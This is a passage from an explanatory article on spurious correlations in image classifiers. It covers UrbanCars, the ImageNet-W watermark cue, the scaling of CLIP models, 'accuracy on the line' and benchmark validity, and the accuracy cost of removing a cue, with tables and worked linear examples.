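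A small invented example shows how a test for one cue can hide reliance on the other. Suppose a classifier gives the car a weight of 1, the background 1.8 and the object 0.6. It adds the weight of a cue that matches the car and subtracts the weight of one that doesn't, and it is right if the total is positive. Someone then removes its reliance on the background, and in the process the weight of the object rises to 1.6:

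| Cues that match the car | Share of images | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 90.25% | 1 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 3.4, right | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, right |
| only the object | 4.75% | 1 − 1.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, wrong | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, right |
| only the background | 4.75% | 1 + 1.8 − 0.6 = 2.2, right | 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, wrong |
| neither | 0.25% | 1 − 1.8 − 0.6 = −1.4, wrong | 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, wrong |

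Both versions of the classifier are right on 95% of the images. A researcher with labels only for the background would see worst-group accuracy rise from 0% to 95%, because 5% of the images have the wrong background and the repaired classifier is right on 95% of those (4.75% of all images). But it now fails whenever the object doesn't match, and nobody would notice without labels for the object.

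Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in real networks. They measured how far accuracy falls, compared with images mixed as in training, when one or both cues don't match the car:

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Cues with labels | Accuracy on the training mix | Drop, wrong background | Drop, wrong object | Drop, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none in training | 97.6% | 15.3 points | 11.2 | 69.2 |
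| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group subsampling | background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group subsampling | object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group subsampling | both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

With labels for one cue, both methods reduced reliance on that cue and increased reliance on the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Even so, when both cues were wrong, accuracy rose from about 28% with standard training to 40% with Group DRO and 57% with subsampling, each using only background labels. With labels for both cues, neither method made either drop larger, but subsampling then had only about 80 images left to train on, which probably explains its 71.1%.

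Methods that guess the groups have the same problem. After one pass through the training data, a standard network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice relies on the mistakes of a briefly trained network. When that first network trained for one pass, the drop for a wrong background shrank to 8.1 points and the drop for a wrong object grew to 13.3. When it trained for two passes, the drop was 23.3 points for a wrong background and 5.3 for a wrong object, so one extra pass changed which cue the method corrected.

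### Why the other cue gains weight

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) explains the effect with a linear model. Suppose the only training example has a core feature and two cues, all with the value 1, and a target of 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training tends towards the smallest weights, which are 2/3 for each feature. If one cue is removed, the other two features have to make up the total, so the remaining cue's weight rises from 2/3 to 1.

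This happens because both cues help predict the same target in training. In a more general linear model, the outcome depends on how the cues and core features are related in the training data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a theory of when the effect occurs and of what a repair achieves if it covers only some of the cues, as repairs with edited training images normally do. The paper also cites a proof that training data alone can't determine which features to rely on, because two causal models can produce the same data but differ in which feature will stay reliable.

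Li and colleagues' own remedy trains a separate last layer on each kind of edited image, such as cars with swapped backgrounds or cars with swapped objects. Another small classifier predicts which change a test image contains and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the accuracy drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no group labels, but it requires knowing every cue in advance and having a way to edit it.

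### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found a previously unnoticed cue in ImageNet. Many training images of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the validation images of that class do. To test whether classifiers rely on it, the researchers added a similar transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image to create ImageNet-W. The watermark lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% and raised its accuracy on cartons from 48% to 88%.

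The rise for cartons is the clearer sign of a spurious feature. The network's average probability for "carton" over all images rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so part of the 26.7-point fall in accuracy probably has other causes, such as the watermark covering part of the object. Zero-shot CLIP networks, whose web training data also contains watermarked cartons, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons too.

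On ImageNet, there is less evidence that reducing one cue increases another. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with various methods and counted a cue as amplified if its measure got worse at all. Just Train Twice raised the gain on cartons from 30 to 32 points, but the class has only 50 validation images, so the difference is one image. Training with added watermarks cut the overall fall in accuracy from 25.4 to 5.8 points and hardly changed the background gap, which went from 5.19 to 5.34 points.

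A clearer example is a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, with only a new last layer trained for ImageNet. It lost 19.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, while the same design trained on ImageNet alone lost 50.4. But its background gap was larger, at 10.4 points compared with 5.4. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the background gap to 4.4 points.

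### Are larger models less dependent on cues?

These problems might matter less over time if making networks larger were enough to make them robust. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models classified images zero-shot, by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a sedan car". Within each of 11 sets of models, only the size of the image network varied.

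| | ImageNet, accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change from a smaller to a larger model in the same set | +2.63 points | −0.56 | −4.22 |
| Comparisons in which the larger model did better / worse | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

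On CelebA, larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, but the advantage disappeared among models that differed only in size. It probably came from other things larger models usually have, such as more training data. On UrbanCars, size made no consistent difference. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

The average loss of 4.22 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that larger networks do worse. It comes entirely from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, in which the "large" network scored between 10 and 48 points lower than the "base" network. Without them, the average change is a gain of about 1.5 points. Sarridis and colleagues also compared every pair of sizes within a set, so a single unusual model can affect several comparisons.

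Curated training data has been credited with gains of up to 25 points. That figure compares the best data set of about two billion images, at 78.7% on UrbanCars, with an unfiltered one at 54.1%, but the two were used to train different kinds of networks. When a filtered and an unfiltered collection from the same project were compared at the billion-image scale, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, while on CelebA the filtered one led by 81.1% to 52.7%.

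A low worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that a zero-shot model uses the background. The country cars in UrbanCars include vans, but the phrases for that class mention only trucks, jeeps and pickups. A model that mistakes vans for urban cars would do badly in some group regardless of the background. However, Sarridis and colleagues found that the correlation between model size and accuracy fell from 0.52 when both cues matched the car to 0.16 when neither did, which suggests that larger models benefit mostly where the cues help. The study doesn't cover proprietary models or models above 3.6 billion parameters.

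### Accuracy on the line

Whether a test's artificial change resembles the changes met in use is a separate question. On many real changes, a network's ordinary test accuracy predicts its accuracy on new data remarkably well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, showed this with more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on test data like its training data against its accuracy on data from elsewhere. After a change of scale, the points lay close to a straight line:

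Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on usual data) + b

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches differences near 0% and 100%. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 95% accuracy on the usual data would score 87.5% on the new data, and one with 99% would score about 95%.

For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, the line explained 99.6% of the variation on this scale. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years, where accuracy on the new data was measured in the region where each model did worst. For photos of animals from cameras in new places, it explained 88.1% for pretrained networks and 53.6% for networks trained from scratch. Changing the size of the training set or the length of training usually moved a model along the line.

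If networks relied heavily on cues that fail elsewhere, we would expect some of the networks that score best on the usual data to score among the worst on the new data. Miller and colleagues found one clear exception to the linear relation between the two scores, in medical images. Networks that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on tissue from a new hospital.

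Miller and colleagues also give a simple model in which a line appears. Two classes differ along some direction in a space with many dimensions. New data has a weaker class difference or more noise, plus a shift in a random direction. A random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a linear classifier uses, so the shift barely affects the classifier, and all classifiers lose accuracy in the same regular way. They note that the line can disappear if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the classifiers. A reversed spurious correlation resembles such a choice, because a direction that the network learned to rely on in training now points to the wrong class.

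### What a valid test requires

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks with this line are flawed. If better accuracy on the usual data always brings better accuracy on the new data, relying on spurious features doesn't lower a model's score on the new data, so the benchmark can't measure the benefit of removing those features. The abstract of a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says that a valid test needs new data in which the spurious correlation is reversed or its signal is sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

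A test can reward reliance on the background even when the correlation between background and bird is slightly weaker than in the usual photographs. Suppose one classifier uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time anywhere. Another uses only the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the usual photographs, so it scores 95% on those. At a new site where the background matches in 92% of photographs, the second classifier still scores higher, by 92% to 90%. The classifier that uses the bird scores higher only when the share of matches falls below 90%.

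Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that Salaudeen and colleagues checked image data sets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that many show accuracy on the line. They recommend prioritizing data sets that don't, and not averaging results across both kinds.

A good average score on a benchmark doesn't show that harmful correlations are rare in practice. In a later paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched common benchmarks for groups of images that break the correlation. They found subsets, sometimes over half of the new data, on which models with higher accuracy on the usual data did worse. For example, MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes chest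 X-ray models that diagnosed better overall but did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or diseases of the lining of the lungs.

A search like this would also pick out mislabelled images, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. Finding such subsets therefore proves little by itself. Subsets that cover half of the data, or that share a diagnosis, are harder to explain by mislabelling.

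The absence of a line doesn't make a benchmark valid either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. For the tissue images, Miller and colleagues suggest that some of the spread may occur because images from the same slide or hospital are similar. Choosing only benchmarks without a line rules out many unsuitable ones, but someone still has to identify the cue and check that it changes.

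Waterbirds meets the condition easily, since the background is uninformative in its test set as a whole. But that change is artificial, so a good score is little evidence of how often a classifier would encounter such images. Benchmarks with natural changes often have the opposite weakness, because the cue may change too little to matter. Zech and colleagues' experiment on detecting pneumonia at three hospital systems comes closest to combining a known cue with real data from elsewhere.

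### What carries over to new real data

The studies of edited and generated training images mostly test on new images from the collections they trained on, so they can't show whether a gain would hold on images from other sources. Rehman and colleagues' classifier, trained only on generated X-rays, is a partial exception because it also did well on real X-rays from two collections that the generator had not been adapted to. However, that result doesn't show that the classifier relied less on any particular cue.

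Evidence on older methods is mostly discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, used seven image collections to compare methods for coping with new kinds of data. Carefully tuned standard training did as well as the best of them. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training, altered training images and methods like Group DRO did no better than standard training on ImageNet-V2, satellite images, or ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) similarly reports that large gaps remained on the natural changes in WILDS, even for methods that excelled on synthetic tasks.

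If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, though, these null results don't show that the methods failed to reduce reliance on spurious features. A network that stops using those features gains no accuracy, and may lose some, on a benchmark where they still predict the label.

In their ImageNet experiments, Li and colleagues used both an artificial test of texture and a test with real pictures. They retrained a ResNet-50's last layer on photographs redrawn in the style of paintings, which keeps shapes and changes textures. The loss of accuracy on images altered in a similar way shrank from 69.4 to 64.0 points. On the real drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, it shrank from 56.2 to 53.2 points, a gain about half as large. With their ensemble of last layers, the gain was 8.4 points on the altered images and 1.3 on ImageNet-R. Retraining the whole network might give different results.

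### When removing a cue costs accuracy

A repair can also make a classifier worse. This can happen when the object is hard to see, as with the matchstick recognisable only by its flame. Khani and Liang show that removing a cue can raise the error even when the core features fully determine the answer.

In their example, the target is y = 2·z₁ + 2·z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features. Suppose the cue is s = z₁ + 1.5·z₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without the cue, the smallest weights that fit the example give the rule 2·z₁, which ignores z₂. With the cue, they give z₁ + s, which equals 2·z₁ + 1.5·z₂ and is much closer to the target, because the cue carries information about z₂, which never varied in training. If the cue were s = z₁ − z₂, the rule would become 2·z₁ − z₂, and removing the cue would help.

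Khani and Liang prove that removing the cue can raise or lower the error, depending on how the core features vary, even when the data are balanced so that the cue and the target are independent in both training and test sets. In their experiments, the effect shrank as the training data grew.

In one of these experiments, a small network learned from 1,000 CelebA portraits to tell whether someone wears lipstick. The cue was whether the person wears earrings, which the network received as an extra input. Removing that input had these effects:

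| People | Share | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The earrings were still visible in the photographs, so this is a milder intervention than editing them out. Even so, accuracy in the worst group rose by almost 26 points, while average accuracy fell by a point.

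Whether to accept such a cost depends partly on how often the cue will be wrong in use. Let q be that share, G the gain in accuracy when the cue is wrong and L the loss when it is right. Removing the cue raises average accuracy if

q · G > (1 − q) · L

In the lipstick example, G is about 7.7 points and L about 5.1, so removing the cue improves average accuracy once the cue is wrong for more than 40% of people. It was wrong for 32% in the data, so a user who expects the same mix and considers all mistakes equally bad should keep it. If some mistakes matter more than others, G and L have to be weighted accordingly. For example, a lung classifier that relies on chest tubes fails on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis may be far worse than a false alarm, so removing the cue could well be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy.

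Users can sometimes avoid most of the loss in accuracy from removing a cue. Khani and Liang used the network with the cue to label 50,000 more portraits, then trained a network without the cue on these and the original 1,000. Its average accuracy was 83.2%, 0.3 points below the network with the cue, and its accuracy for people with only earrings was 58.7%. With this method, the second network learns what the first learned from the cue but doesn't need the cue as an input. The method helped less on a collection of online comments, where some of the labels were biased.
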